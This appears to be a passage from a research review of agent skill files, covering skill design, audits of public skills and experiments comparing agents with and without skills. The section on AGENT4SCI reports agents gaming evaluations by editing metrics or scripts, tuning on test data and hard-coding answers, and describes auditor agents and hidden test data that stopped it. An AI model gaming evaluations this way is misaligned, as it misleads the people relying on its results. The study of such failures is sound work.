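| Name | audit-citations | Yes. A validator can check its length and characters. |
| Description, with trigger | Checks whether cited sources exist and support the sentences that cite them. Use before releasing any report with references. | Partly. The model normally decides whether to load the skill, but a harness could require an audit before every release. |
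| Limits of use | Do not use this skill to judge whether a study is sound or whether the report answers the user's question. | No |
| Step 1 | Split the report into single claims. Label each one descriptive, comparative or causal. | Partly. A program can find missing labels but not wrong ones. |
| Step 2 | Run scripts/lookup.py on every reference. If it finds no match, search a second database. Delete the reference if that fails too. | Yes, if the harness runs the script and controls the release |
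| Step 3 | Open each source and copy the passage that bears on the claim. | Partly. A program can check the log for the source and search its text for the passage. |
| Step 4 | Compare the passage with the claim. If the claim is causal, look for a comparison group and for other explanations. Choose a verdict: supported, too broad, contradicted or unsupported. | No. A program can only reject a verdict that is not on the list. |
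| Step 5 | If a source will not open, look for a free copy once. If there is none, write "not checked" and the reason, and ask the user for the text. Never infer support from the title or from memory. | Partly. A program can reject "supported" when the log shows that the agent never opened the source. |
| Step 6 | Make the smallest edit that fixes the claim. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every sentence you change. | Partly. A program can detect a changed sentence and demand a new verdict. |
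| Output | Run scripts/check_table.py on the finished table. It must have one row for each pair of claim and source. | Mostly. A program can check the columns and compare the rows with the citations in the report. |

Suppose the hospital report also cites Okafor 2019, an invented article behind a paywall, for a claim about staff time. A correct audit would produce this table:

| Claim | Type | Source | Passage | Verdict | Action |
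| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text reminders cut missed appointments by 30% | Causal | Harlow 2021, opened | "Missed appointments fell from 20% to 14% after the clinic began sending reminders." | Too broad | Write that missed appointments fell by 30% at one clinic after it introduced reminders and extended its opening hours |
| Text reminders cut missed appointments by 30% | Causal | Petersen 2022, no record | None | Unsupported | Delete the reference |
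| Text reminders save staff time | Causal | Okafor 2019, paywall | None | Not checked | Leave the claim out until the user supplies the article |

Only step 4, which depends on the model, can correct the word "cut". The audit does not catch the missing age limit because the skill excludes the user's question from its scope.

An agent could skip every step and still write a tidy table, because the format has no field that makes it run lookup.py. The optional allowed-tools field only lists tools the skill may use without further approval. The harness would have to compare the table with its own log to catch an invented audit.

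### What automatic inspections find

*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 138,133 public SKILL.md files and ran 31 automatic checks on each. Of these files, 89.3% failed at least one of the 14 checks derived from official documentation, and 91.8% failed at least one of the full 31. The average file had 2.5 defects. The table gives some examples.

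| Defect | Share of files |
| --- | --- |
| The description lacks guidance on when to use the skill | 52.3% |
| The instructions repeat the skill's name as a heading | 44.3% |
| The main file contains too many examples | 32.1% |
| The file contains installation notes, change histories, licence text or unfinished passages | 16.8% |
| The instructions exceed 500 lines | 10.4% |
| The file contains passwords or keys, personal file paths or commands that bypass safety checks | 5.8% |

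Many of the files in the 89.3% may break none of the official specification's mandatory rules, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as violating it. Nearly all of the files have the two required fields, a name (98.5%) and a description (98.1%). The specification only recommends guidance on when to use the skill, and it does not mention repeated headings. Some of the 14 checks draw on the Claude Code documentation instead. The researchers warn against concluding that "92% of skills are broken".

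A missing trigger is more serious than a repeated heading because the agent may never load the skill. To test how description defects affect search, Zhang and colleagues built a keyword search over the descriptions of 20,000 skills and generated queries from information about each skill's repository. The search ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when its description had no defects and 82.6% of the time when it had at least one. This modest gap may not carry over to agents, which usually choose a skill by having a model read all the descriptions.

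They tested each check on one artificial file with the defect and one without it. This confirms that the checks work on simple cases, but it doesn't measure how often they misjudge real files. For example, a skill that teaches agents to recognise malicious instructions may fail the check for such instructions because it quotes some. Most of the skills are for software development, so the percentages may differ for research skills.

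None of the 31 checks looks for a step in which the agent verifies its work, but a smaller study does. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) examined 238 popular skills for 26 "smells", a programmers' term for signs of poor design. They collected writing advice from 29 web pages and kept each recommendation supported by most of the pages that discussed it. Each smell is a departure from one of these recommendations. Scripts detected five of the smells, and Qwen3.6-27B judged the other 21.

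Only one skill had no smells, and the average was 10.5. These are some that matter for research:

| Smell | What the skill lacks | Share of skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rationalization loophole | Guidance against skipping required steps or explaining them away | 94% |
| Never asks human | A way for the agent to ask a person for feedback | 77% |
| No progress tracking | A record of which steps are complete | 71% |
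| No validation step | A check on the output, with a chance to fix it | 69% |
| No guardrails | Instructions that stop the agent from attempting an unsuitable or impossible task | 67% |

The most common smell resembles the most common failure in the logs that Fei and colleagues studied, in which agents found a serious flaw and kept their conclusion anyway. This resemblance does not show that a warning in the skill would have prevented those failures. Hong and colleagues ran no agents and describe the effect of smells on performance as an open question.

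Twenty of the 26 smells are defined by something missing, which a short skill for a simple task may not need. Zhang and colleagues cite a 24-line skill from the web development project React as an example of good writing. A file that short has little room for a decision tree, a progress record, a feedback step and the other elements whose absence counts as a smell.

The rates for individual smells are also uncertain. On 53 files that two of the researchers labeled themselves, Qwen's labels agreed fairly well overall with theirs (an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect). But the researchers found that 19 of those 53 skills offered several tools without recommending one, while the automatic detector found only 19 among all 238.

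Hong and colleagues also followed 142 of the skills through their versions over 35 weeks and found that smells rarely disappeared once present. Perhaps the developers never noticed them, or the skills worked well enough without the missing parts.

### An audit of medical research skills

Reading a file does not reveal whether its scripts work. Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *MedSkillAudit*, therefore combine inspection with test runs. Their audit first rejects skills with basic faults, such as frequent crashes or security holes. Claude then tries out each remaining skill on three to seven inputs. For all but a general category of skills, the audit rejects any that produce fabricated citations, sample sizes or p-values, confuse correlation with causation, give a direct diagnosis or generate broken code. The others receive a score out of 100:

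final score = 0.4 × score for the files + 0.6 × average score for the test runs.

A skill needs 75 points for limited release and 85 for full release, and the audit rejects anything below 60.

Two medical experts rated the same 75 skills, which came from two development teams. By their consensus, 57.3% were not ready even for limited release, and 12 belonged in the reject category. One of the 12, a tool for forecasting research funding, returned mock data as if they were real database results. Another contained mock funding data that its SKILL.md did not disclose. An agent that used either skill as written would report fabricated data.

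Inspection alone can catch some of these faults. One rejected skill had a SKILL.md that described several functions, but its scripts folder was empty. In six skills, the documentation looked complete but the generated code did not work, and this became clear only when the skills were run during the audit.

The next table compares how closely the audit agreed with the experts' consensus and how closely the experts agreed with each other. The intraclass correlation measures agreement between numerical scores, and 1 is perfect. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close but not identical.

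| Measure | Expert with expert | Audit with consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality score (intraclass correlation) | 0.300 | 0.449 |
| Release category (weighted kappa) | 0.270 | 0.215 |
| Same release category | 37.3% | 29.3% |
| Same or neighbouring category | 74.7% | 82.7% |

The higher agreement on scores that Hou and colleagues emphasise comes from a comparison that favours the audit. The consensus score is the average of two experts' scores, which is easier to agree with than a single expert's score because averaging cancels out some of each expert's error. The confidence intervals also overlap widely. On the practical question of which release category a skill belongs in, the audit matched the consensus less often than the experts matched each other. The experts' scores differed by 13.8 points on average, so they are not a firm standard either.

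For academic writing skills, agreement on scores was negative (−0.567), meaning that the audit tended to give lower scores to the skills that the experts rated higher. The audit had deducted points for length and treated standard scientific hedging as a sign of AI writing. Hedging often keeps a claim within its evidence, so a developer who revised a skill to score better might end up with more unsupported claims.

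### Writing practices in skills that worked

The advice behind the smells came from web pages. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, instead compared skills that worked with skills that did not. For each of 23 tasks, they gave agents several published skills, one at a time, and ran each skill three times with each of three model-harness combinations.

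The researchers started with ten comparisons in which one skill led to success in all three runs and another to failure in all three. Claude Opus 4.6 compared the skill files, trajectories and final products and proposed explanations. Two of the researchers checked these explanations against the evidence, looked for counterexamples and added less clear-cut cases. They arrived at 17 practices and grouped them into five stages.

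| Stage | What the skill should do |
| --- | --- |
| Preparation | State when it applies; link each reference file to the step that needs it; list the necessary software; list the necessary access rights |
| Adaptation | Explain how to choose methods and settings; define the data, including units and missing values; mark which parts of an example to replace |
| Implementation | Include every file it mentions; explain how to run each script; state which steps depend on others; state what any alternative method must preserve |
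| Verification | Define what counts as a pass; check the final product; state which changes require a new check |
| Correction | Explain how to diagnose and fix failures; state when to stop retrying; keep justified criteria in place during repairs |

Several of these practices address failures from the case studies. Trehan and Chopra's coding agent replaced a slow tree search with a standard method that no longer tested the hypothesis. A rule stating what alternative methods must preserve would have prohibited that change, though the agent could still have ignored it. Step 6 of the citation audit is another example, because a corrected sentence may need a different source.

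The list also conflicts with some of the advice from web pages. Hong and colleagues count an exact series of commands as a smell because it leaves the agent no room to adapt, and one of their examples is a list of script calls with all their settings. Cheng and colleagues recommend instructions that the agent can execute, including the required settings. Both could be right for different steps, since an agent may need an exact command to convert a file but needs criteria to choose a statistical method.

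Reading a skill closely can also help in choosing one. Cheng and colleagues had a model rank the skills for each task by how many of the required operations their files supported. Runs using the skill ranked first succeeded 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points more often than runs using the skill ranked first by general relevance, a difference of only three or four successes in 69 runs. The researchers developed this ranking after studying the same tasks, so it may do less well on new ones.

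The 17 practices are associated with skills that work, but they may not be the reason those skills work. Working and failing skills may differ in many ways at once, and nobody added a single practice to a skill and ran the agents again. The tasks also had automatic pass-or-fail tests, which most research reports lack. Because the prompts explicitly asked the agents to use the skill, the study could not test whether a clear trigger helps an agent find a skill on its own.

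## Experiments comparing agents with and without skills

Most of the experiments below measure whether a skill helps an agent pass a test or raise a score, and only one counts unsupported answers.

### The paired design

In a paired experiment, an agent attempts the same task with and without the skill installed, while the model, harness, time limit and scoring stay the same. The gain on a task is the pass rate with the skill minus the pass rate without it. The overall effect is the average gain across tasks.

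Testing an agent with and without a skill on the same tasks matters because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose an agent passes three tasks 0%, 40% and 90% of the time without a skill, and 10%, 60% and 100% of the time with it. The pass rate rises on every task, by an average of about 13 points. If the researchers had tested the skill on one set of tasks and the unaided agent on another, slightly harder tasks in the first set could have hidden the entire gain. Each task also needs several runs, because the same agent may pass once and fail the next time.

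Researchers also have to decide whether to mention the skill to the agent. If they do, as Cheng and colleagues did, they measure the value of the instructions alone. If they only install the skill, the result also depends on whether the agent notices and opens it, as in ordinary use.

### Curated and self-written skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tasks built to compare agents that have no skills, agents given curated skills that people selected and checked, and agents that write their own skills. A script tests each task's output, so no model has to judge it. The task instructions never mention the skills, and the team rejects skills that contain a task's answer.

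The team has since expanded the study.

| | First version (February 2026) | Expanded version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Trajectories | 7,308 in all three conditions | 9,396 without skills or with curated ones |
| Pass rate without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Pass rate with curated skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Average gain from curated skills | 16.2 points | 16.6 points |
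| Effect of self-written skills | −1.3 points on average | −8.1 to −11.5 points |

The gain from curated skills hardly changed, although the newer models pass more tasks without skills. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

Some of the largest gains came from skills that specified the right method. In one task, agents had to use US river data to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With the curated skill, which gives the standard distribution used by US government hydrologists and explains how to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The failures without the skill resemble a common kind of unsupported claim in the AutoResearch logs, where the code runs but the method cannot establish the conclusion.

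The average gain is probably larger than a typical skill would achieve. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance, and the team chose skills from the top quarter on its own quality scale. These skills averaged 10.1 points out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Even so, they lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks.

The gain from skills also depended on the harness. Three models ran both in their developer's own harness and in the open-source OpenHands, and all three gained more from skills in their developer's harness. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. Li and colleagues report that some harnesses reliably retrieve and use skills, while in others the agent acknowledges a skill but then does not use it.

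The paper also recommends short skills. Scores rose by 19.0 to 21.5 points on tasks with short or medium-length skills, but by 0.7 points on tasks with the longest documentation. These groups contain different tasks, however, so differences other than skill length could explain the gap, and the longest group has only five tasks.

The two versions tested self-written skills differently. In the first version, agents wrote down relevant procedures before solving the task, which made little difference. Li and colleagues concluded that models cannot reliably write the procedures that help them. In the expanded version, one agent session writes the skill without solving the task, and a fresh session attempts the task with it. All three combinations tested this way did worse than with no skill. Codex with GPT-5.5, for example, fell from 46.8% to 35.5%.

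An audit of some of these runs found that the content of the skill was often not to blame:

- Ten of 12 audited trajectories from Codex and Gemini CLI never mention the self-written skill, so its content cannot have affected the outcome.
- In Claude Code, both sessions shared a single trial. On one task, writing the skill used up the trial before the solver produced anything.
- On a task about reading vital signs from radar data, the self-written skill omitted a cross-check that the curated skill included. Its own plausibility limits were too loose to reject an implausible result.

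The clearest success was on a web design task. The agent that wrote the skill had seen the task's environment and listed the exact components to fix, so the skill was not a reusable procedure either. The experiment therefore shows that this way of producing skills made agents worse, but not that models write bad skills in general.

### A skill for each observed failure

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fail, then wrote skills to address those failures. Their test suite, AGENT4SCI, contains 20 published benchmarks in which a machine-learning model performs a scientific task, such as forecasting forest carbon or designing RNA. For each benchmark, an agent receives the paper, code, data and best published model, and has 12 hours and eight powerful GPUs to improve the score.

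The measure is relative improvement. If b is the published model's score as the team reproduced it and s is the agent's score, then

improvement = 100 × (s − b) ÷ |b|,

with the sign reversed when a lower score is better. For example, cutting an error from 0.604 to 0.515 is an improvement of 14.7%.

Without skills, the mean improvement was 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4% for GPT-5.4 in Codex. Most of the improvement came from routine engineering, such as adjusting training settings or using a larger network. Zhong and colleagues found three recurring failures in the agents' trajectories and wrote a skill for each.

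| Failure | Example | Skill | What the agent has to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misjudged novelty | The agent presented a standard learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough | Research ideation, at the start of the run | Review the literature through four subagents, then try bold ideas before safe ones |
| Unused resources | Experiments ran one after another while GPUs stood idle | Experiment management, during the work | Keep every GPU busy, test code briefly before a full run, and diagnose failed runs |
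| Early collapse into small tweaks | After one good result in the first hour, the agent spent the rest of the run tuning around it | Checklist, once an hour | Ask whether it is only tweaking settings, and propose new ideas if so |

The ideation skill gives the agent the persona of a "crazy research scientist" who despises routine tuning. The agent must give a hypothesis and a rationale for each bold experiment and consider whether the idea would really surprise an expert.

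Early collapse fits the definition of drift because the agent gradually abandons its plan to try different approaches. The remedy is a checklist that the harness triggers through a hook, a script that runs when the agent calls a tool, so the agent doesn't have to remember to use it. The agent still answers the checklist's questions itself and can answer them badly.

With all three skills, the mean improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex. Opus did better with the skills than without them on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, and Codex did better on 12. But on five benchmarks, Codex with skills scored below the published model.

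Five benchmarks account for about two thirds of the increase in Opus's average improvement with skills, and the median improvement rose only from about 5.6% to 8.5%. On one of the five, which concerns the flow of electricity through a power grid, Opus cut the model's error by 64.4% without skills. With skills, it made the error measure the main training objective, because that measure follows from the laws of physics and needs no labelled data. It then used the network's prediction as the starting point for solving the exact equations, and the error fell by 91.0%.

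When Zhong and colleagues repeated the run without skills, Opus's improvement on this benchmark ranged from 29.4% to 65.3%. They did not report repeated runs with skills, so the size of the gain from skills on any single benchmark is uncertain.

They also tested the skills only as a set, so the scores cannot show whether each skill repaired the failure it was written for, or whether one of them produced most of the gain. A longer run suggests that the checklist does not always work. In three days on a harder version of the power-grid task, Opus had all three skills but spent the last 60 hours tuning learning rates, which the checklist was written to prevent.

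The skills contain no benchmark-specific instructions, but Zhong and colleagues wrote them after studying failures on the same 20 benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. They developed the skills from Claude Code's trajectories, so the improvement in Codex is some evidence that the skills transfer to another model.

### Why the evaluation gaming stopped

AGENT4SCI also produced a result about integrity, which has a different cause. In a pilot study, agents worked with the original code and data of five benchmarks. In 5 of the 12 tasks, they engaged in severe evaluation gaming, which means raising the measured score without making the model better. They did this in four ways:

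- evaluating the model on a favourable part of the test data and reporting the result as the overall score;
- using the test data to choose a model or its settings;
- changing the metric or the evaluation script;
- writing the answers directly into the output or copying them from earlier runs.

Zhong and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily deliberate. Scientific code often lacks a fixed split between training and test data or a clear definition of the metric, so an agent can choose whichever split or definition gives the best score.

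For the main experiment, they rebuilt the environment by reproducing each published result, fixing the data splits and removing the test data from the agent's working environment. They also divided each run among three agents. One improves the model, another scores it on the hidden test data with a standard script, and an auditor reads the logs and files for signs of misconduct.

The auditor flagged none of the 80 runs in the main comparison, which covered four agents on 20 benchmarks. These agents had no added skills, so skills cannot explain the result. Zhong and colleagues credit the new protocol, which is plausible because it made some kinds of gaming impossible. An agent cannot tune a model on data it does not have, and it gains nothing by reporting only favourable results when another agent computes the score. As with evidence gates, the protection does not depend on the agent obeying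 an instruction. But so much changed after the pilot that the comparison cannot show which change mattered most.

The clean result also depends on how well the auditors detect gaming. Models from three companies each detected all five known cases from the pilot, and they agreed that 40 of the later runs were clean. People who checked 15 of the audit reports on clean runs also agreed. This is good evidence that the auditors catch blatant gaming, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they could still miss subtler behaviour, such as a convenient interpretation of the task.

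Hidden test data also protect against honest mistakes. In a three-day run with skills, Codex combined dozens of models to forecast forest carbon and reduced its error on the validation data by 37%. Only one model was scored on the hidden test data, and its error was 25% higher than the published model's. A report based on the agent's own figures would have claimed a large improvement.

### Which failures a skill repairs

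AGENT4SCI's skills are based on the idea that a known failure indicates its remedy. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested this by varying the model, skill, harness and budget separately. They collected about 720,000 trajectories across four models and nine benchmarks.

The smallest of the four models, Qwen3.5-9B, produced most of the skills. It wrote some in a single attempt, improved others through repeated scoring, and distilled others from its own trajectories. When a distilled skill did not beat a short human-written one, the researchers usually kept the human-written version. All four models then used the same skills.

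The harness had four levels, each building on the one before. The minimal version used little more than the benchmark's own prompt. The next imposed a standard format for answers or tool calls. The third returned error messages and allowed up to three retries, and the fourth had the agent revise its work once more. The table shows how many points Qwen3.5-9B's score changed when it had a skill.

| Benchmark and skill | Minimal harness | Standard format | Error feedback | Final revision |
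| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a supplied text; short human-written skill | +66.2 | +18.4 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Questions that require several searches; skill written in one attempt | −22.8 | −22.0 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
| Following an organisation's procedures; skill improved by scoring | +13.5 | +15.2 | +13.3 | +3.6 |

The skill in the first row contained an instruction to answer with the shortest suitable phrase from the text. Without it, the model answered in full sentences and failed a test that required an exact match, although 96.1% of its responses contained the right answer. A harness that enforced the format made the skill almost unnecessary. The skill added 66.2 points without the harness and 2.2 points with it, an interaction of −64.0 points.

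In the search task, the skill led the model to repeat badly formed commands until it ran out of turns. Error messages let the model correct the commands, which changed the skill's effect from a large loss to a small gain.

The skill for following procedures remained useful until the final revision because it added a missing check on payment conditions. Without it, the agent made payments whose conditions had not been met, and the payment system raised no error for the harness to report back.

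Jin and colleagues then labelled the cause of each failed run and matched it with a remedy before looking at any results: a skill for procedural failures, a richer harness for execution and format failures, and a stronger model for failures of knowledge or reasoning. They then compared the matched remedy with the average of the other remedies.

| Kind of failure | Matched remedy | Advantage over the other remedies | 95% interval |
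| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Execution or format | Richer harness | +9.6 points | 4.8 to 13.9 |
| Knowledge or reasoning | Stronger model | +64.5 points | 58.7 to 70.2 |
| Procedure | Skill | +3.8 points | −5.7 to 14.5 |

A skill was not reliably the best remedy, even for failures that looked procedural. In about 60% of all comparisons, no single remedy led to success.

In AGENT4SCI, people wrote the skills after reading the failed trajectories, whereas the skills that Jin and colleagues tested came mostly from a small model, so the two results do not contradict each other. On five of seven benchmarks, the small model's distilled version did no better than a few lines written by a person. When a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, rebuilt the skills for two benchmarks, one improved, one got worse and the others hardly changed. The test is therefore better evidence against automatically written skills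 than against skills in general.

Error feedback helped mainly when a failure left a visible sign. On the questions about a supplied text, it rescued 76.9% of Qwen3.5-9B's failures with an error signal and 1.3% of those without one. Unsupported claims, like the improper payment, usually leave no such sign. When an agent writes without support that reminders "cut" missed appointments, no program crashes and no tool returns an error. A harness that only reports errors will miss the claim, so a skill, a gate or a reviewer has to check for it.

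### How a skill changes a trajectory

A higher score does not show what the agent did differently. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 528 sets of three matched trajectories. In each set, an agent worked once without earlier experience, once with cleaned-up records of earlier runs, and once with a skill distilled from those records. Because the records and the skill have the same source, any difference between the trajectories that used them comes from how the experience was presented.

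The agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with the skill, 59.1% without help and 55.9% with the records. The skill's advantage over the records was 6.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.4. Its advantage over no help was 2.8 points, which could easily be chance.

A language model then labelled how each skill had affected the run. It labelled 65.7% of cases "procedural anchoring", meaning that the skill supplied a usable order of steps, a checklist, a series of tools or a plan for verification. The skill mainly supplied knowledge that the agent lacked in only 4.5% of cases. In the remaining cases, the skill warned of a pitfall, had no real effect or made things worse.

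A person closely agreed with the model's grouping of successes and failures into the categories Jiang and colleagues used (a kappa of 0.95), but did not check the labels for how the skills worked. The 4.5% may also be low because these skills came from agents' own runs. A person writing a skill can include knowledge that the agent would not have found, such as the right distribution for flood data.

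The failures changed as well. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each was the main problem.

| Failure | No help | Records of earlier runs | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software or environment not set up correctly | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Ran out of time | 1.7 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Wrong algorithm or logic | 8.3 | 11.0 | 7.4 |
| Checked the work without running it | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
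| Misapplied or ignored the guidance | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

Skills nearly eliminated set-up problems, which have a fixed solution that an agent can write down and reuse. They barely reduced the failure most relevant to grounding, in which the agent accepts its work after reading it rather than running it. They also introduced a new problem in a tenth of runs, when the agent ignored its skill or followed it where it did not fit.

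Jiang and colleagues tested two agents on three benchmarks, with and without skills written from earlier runs. Skills based on five successful runs improved results in all six combinations, by 11 to 29 points. Skills based on five failed runs worsened results in all six, by 2 to 11 points. When the runs were mixed, the agent writing the skill usually needed labels showing which runs had failed. In one case, skills based on three successes and two failures led to a pass rate of 74.6% with labels and 40.0% without them. An agent that mistakes its failures for successes may therefore include its errors in the skills it writes.

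In practice, an agent also has to find the right skill in a library. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the share of skills opened by the agent that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the success rate hardly changed (36.4% and 39.3%). Related skills may have worked just as well, or the skills may have mattered little on these tasks.

### Unsupported answers with and without a skill

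These four studies provide very little direct evidence on grounding. None of them compares the number of invented references with and without a skill, or tests whether a skill reduces unsupported claims in an agent's research reports. The closest is a small test by Jin and colleagues with 300 short factual questions from SimpleQA.

Qwen3.5-9B could answer few of the questions from memory. Jin and colleagues gave it either a skill built from facts in the training questions or a short human-written skill with instructions to request any fact it could not recall. In some conditions, they also gave it passages from the sources listed for the question. The table converts their accuracy figures into numbers of questions.

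| Condition | Right | Wrong | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 15 | 263 | 22 |
| Skill containing facts from other questions | 19 | 251 | 30 |
| Skill that tells the model to request missing facts | 6 | 45 | 249 |
| The same skill, with passages supplied on request | 180 | 54 | 66 |
| No skill, with passages supplied for every question | 216 | 34 | 50 |

With the skill for requesting facts, which is only a few lines of text, the model guessed much less often and gave 83% fewer wrong answers. But it did not become a good judge of what it knew. The number of right answers also fell, from 15 to 6, and most of the answers it still gave were wrong.

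With this skill, accuracy drops from 5% to 2%, but the total score improves from −248 to −39 if each wrong answer loses one point, as in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 50%. Researchers who report only pass rates could therefore reject a skill that prevents most false statements.

The test covers one small model and short questions, so the effect may be a different size for a stronger agent writing a long report. The passages also came from sources already known to be relevant, which a real search would have to find first. With that advantage, supplying the passages for every question produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones than any condition with a skill.

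## What skill comparisons really measure

An agent can score higher with a skill even when the skill's advice is useless. The gain may be due to chance, the skill may supply a rule that is graded but missing from the prompt, or the agent may do better with any long, orderly prompt. Most of the studies that test these explanations use automatically graded programming or data tasks rather than reports with citations.

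### Chance

Suppose an agent passes a task 60% of the time with or without a skill, and a researcher runs it five times each way. The number of passes will be the same with and without the skill only about 25% of the time. In the other 75% of experiments, the observed pass rates will differ by at least 20 percentage points, and in a third of all experiments they will differ by at least 40. These differences are equally likely to make the skill look useful or harmful. With 50 runs each way, a gap of 20 points or more would appear only about 5% of the time.

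In SkillsBench, curated skills raised pass rates by 16.6 points on average, but each agent attempted each task at most three times with the skill and three times without it. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 8,769 of the benchmark's public runs. They shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" among each agent's runs on a task, recalculated the average gain and repeated this 100,000 times. Shuffling removes any real effect of the skill, so the results show how large a gap chance alone can produce. On 30 of the 83 tasks, the observed gain was clearly larger than the gains from shuffling. Average scores fell on 13 tasks, but none of these losses was significant.

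The average gain is therefore real, but the data provide much less information about losses. Three runs per arm can reliably detect a loss on a task only if it exceeds roughly 24 points, so a skill that lowers the score by 10 points would usually be missed. Zhang and Long also used some of the runs to pick out cases in which a skill seemed to hurt, then checked those cases in runs they had set aside. The average loss shrank from 55.6 points to 6.9, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.9. Much of the apparent harm came from selecting unlucky runs, but some of it was probably real.

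Switching off a skill wherever the agent seems to manage without it leads to the same error. One such rule loads the skill only if the agent scores below 80% without it. On the recorded runs, this rule appeared to gain 2.7 points over always loading the skill. But it gained 3.5 points on shuffled data, where skills had no effect, and nothing on runs that Zhang and Long had set aside. An agent with a true pass rate of 70% will pass three unaided runs in a row about a third of the time. The rule then skips the skill and is credited with a perfect score that the agent is unlikely to repeat.

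Testing many skills at once creates further false positives. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) compares agents with and without each skill on ten software requirements, and calls a skill "golden" if the improvement has a p-value below 0.05. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) applied this rule to 392 combinations of skill and agent. Five were golden, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Still, the five results were not due to chance alone, because the same skills produced an average gain of 7.9 points with the other three agents.

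### Grading rules that appear only in the skill

Zhang and Long also compared the prompts, skills and grading scripts in SkillsBench. They found three tasks in which grading depended on a rule or definition that was in the skill but not in the prompt.

| Task | What only the skill supplied | Score without skill | Score with skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculate a distance from earthquake data | The map projection to use | 3.8% | 71.2% |
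| Analyse protein data in a spreadsheet | An instruction to save the calculated values along with the formulas | 9.3% | 79.6% |
| Analyse flood risk | What counts as a flood | 1.5% | 69.7% |

They confirmed the first two cases by giving the grader answers that differed only in the unstated requirement. Three ways of measuring distance all led to the same earthquake but gave distances of 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometres. The grader accepts only answers within 10 metres of the second figure, which depends on the projection named in the skill. In the other test, two spreadsheets had identical formulas, but the one with saved values passed all six checks and the one without them passed three.

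The evidence for the flood task is weaker because it comes only from reading the code. This appears to be the flood task described earlier, where the gain seemed to come from choosing the right statistical method. Some of that gain may instead have come from learning the grader's definition of a flood.

The three tasks account for 17% of the total gain in the reanalysis. Without them, the average gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points, so these leaks explain only a small part of what SkillsBench found. Not all of the gain on the three tasks is suspect, since saving calculated values is good practice in any spreadsheet. Zhang and Long have published corrected prompts that state the missing rules, but they have not run agents on them, and they did not fully audit every task.

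A skill can fit a test too closely even if it contains no grading rules. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the first version, notes that contributors wrote the skills alongside their own tasks. One task asks how hedge funds' holdings changed between two quarters, and its skill includes a script for exactly those quarters. The critique proposes that one person write the task and another write the skill from a general description of the work.

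Runs without skills can be flawed too. Zhang and Long found that the OpenHands harness listed 48 built-in skills in four of the six no-skill runs they could examine. This may be one reason skills seemed to add less in OpenHands than in the developers' own harnesses, although there is not enough data to tell.

### Placebos and texts of equal length

A placebo skill can separate the effect of a skill's advice from the effect of its form. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one skill for each of four kinds of work: cleaning data, querying databases, running statistical tests and producing structured reports. Nine model configurations then attempted 56 tasks three times under each condition. They passed 68.3% of the tasks with no skill, 67.5% with the full skill and 66.9% with the placebo, which was equally long but gave instructions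 about office supplies. None of these differences was significant, and removing the skills' examples or reference notes had no reliable effect.

A skill's general advice may sometimes have overridden a task's specific instruction. For example, one task asked for missing ages to be replaced with the median, but the skill's notes recommended copying the previous value. With the notes included, the output followed them and failed. Huang added an instruction for the models to put the task first. This fixed 12 of the 23 cases in which the skill had turned a pass into a failure, but 12 other passes became failures.

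The models in this test answered in one step and could not run code, so the result may not apply to agents. An effect of one to three points is also still possible with this sample. Huang did not test any expert-written skills.

Comparing a skill with a text of equal length can also help explain a drop in pass rate. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, matched 31 public web-development skills to 50 projects, and the average pass rate of all four models tested went down. They then replaced each skill with an unrelated one of about the same length. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

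| Model | Matching skill, compared with none | Unrelated skill, compared with none | Matching skill, compared with unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The extra text alone caused most of the harm for Sonnet and Qwen, so a shorter skill might be harmless for them. Length hardly mattered for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, and the advice itself seems to have caused the harm. These effects are small, and the total effect for GPT-5.1 could be due to chance. A skill's measured effect on one model also barely predicted its effect on another (correlations between −0.08 and 0.12). Noise pulls such correlations toward zero, so the true correlations may be higher, but a team cannot assume that a skill tested on one model will work on another.

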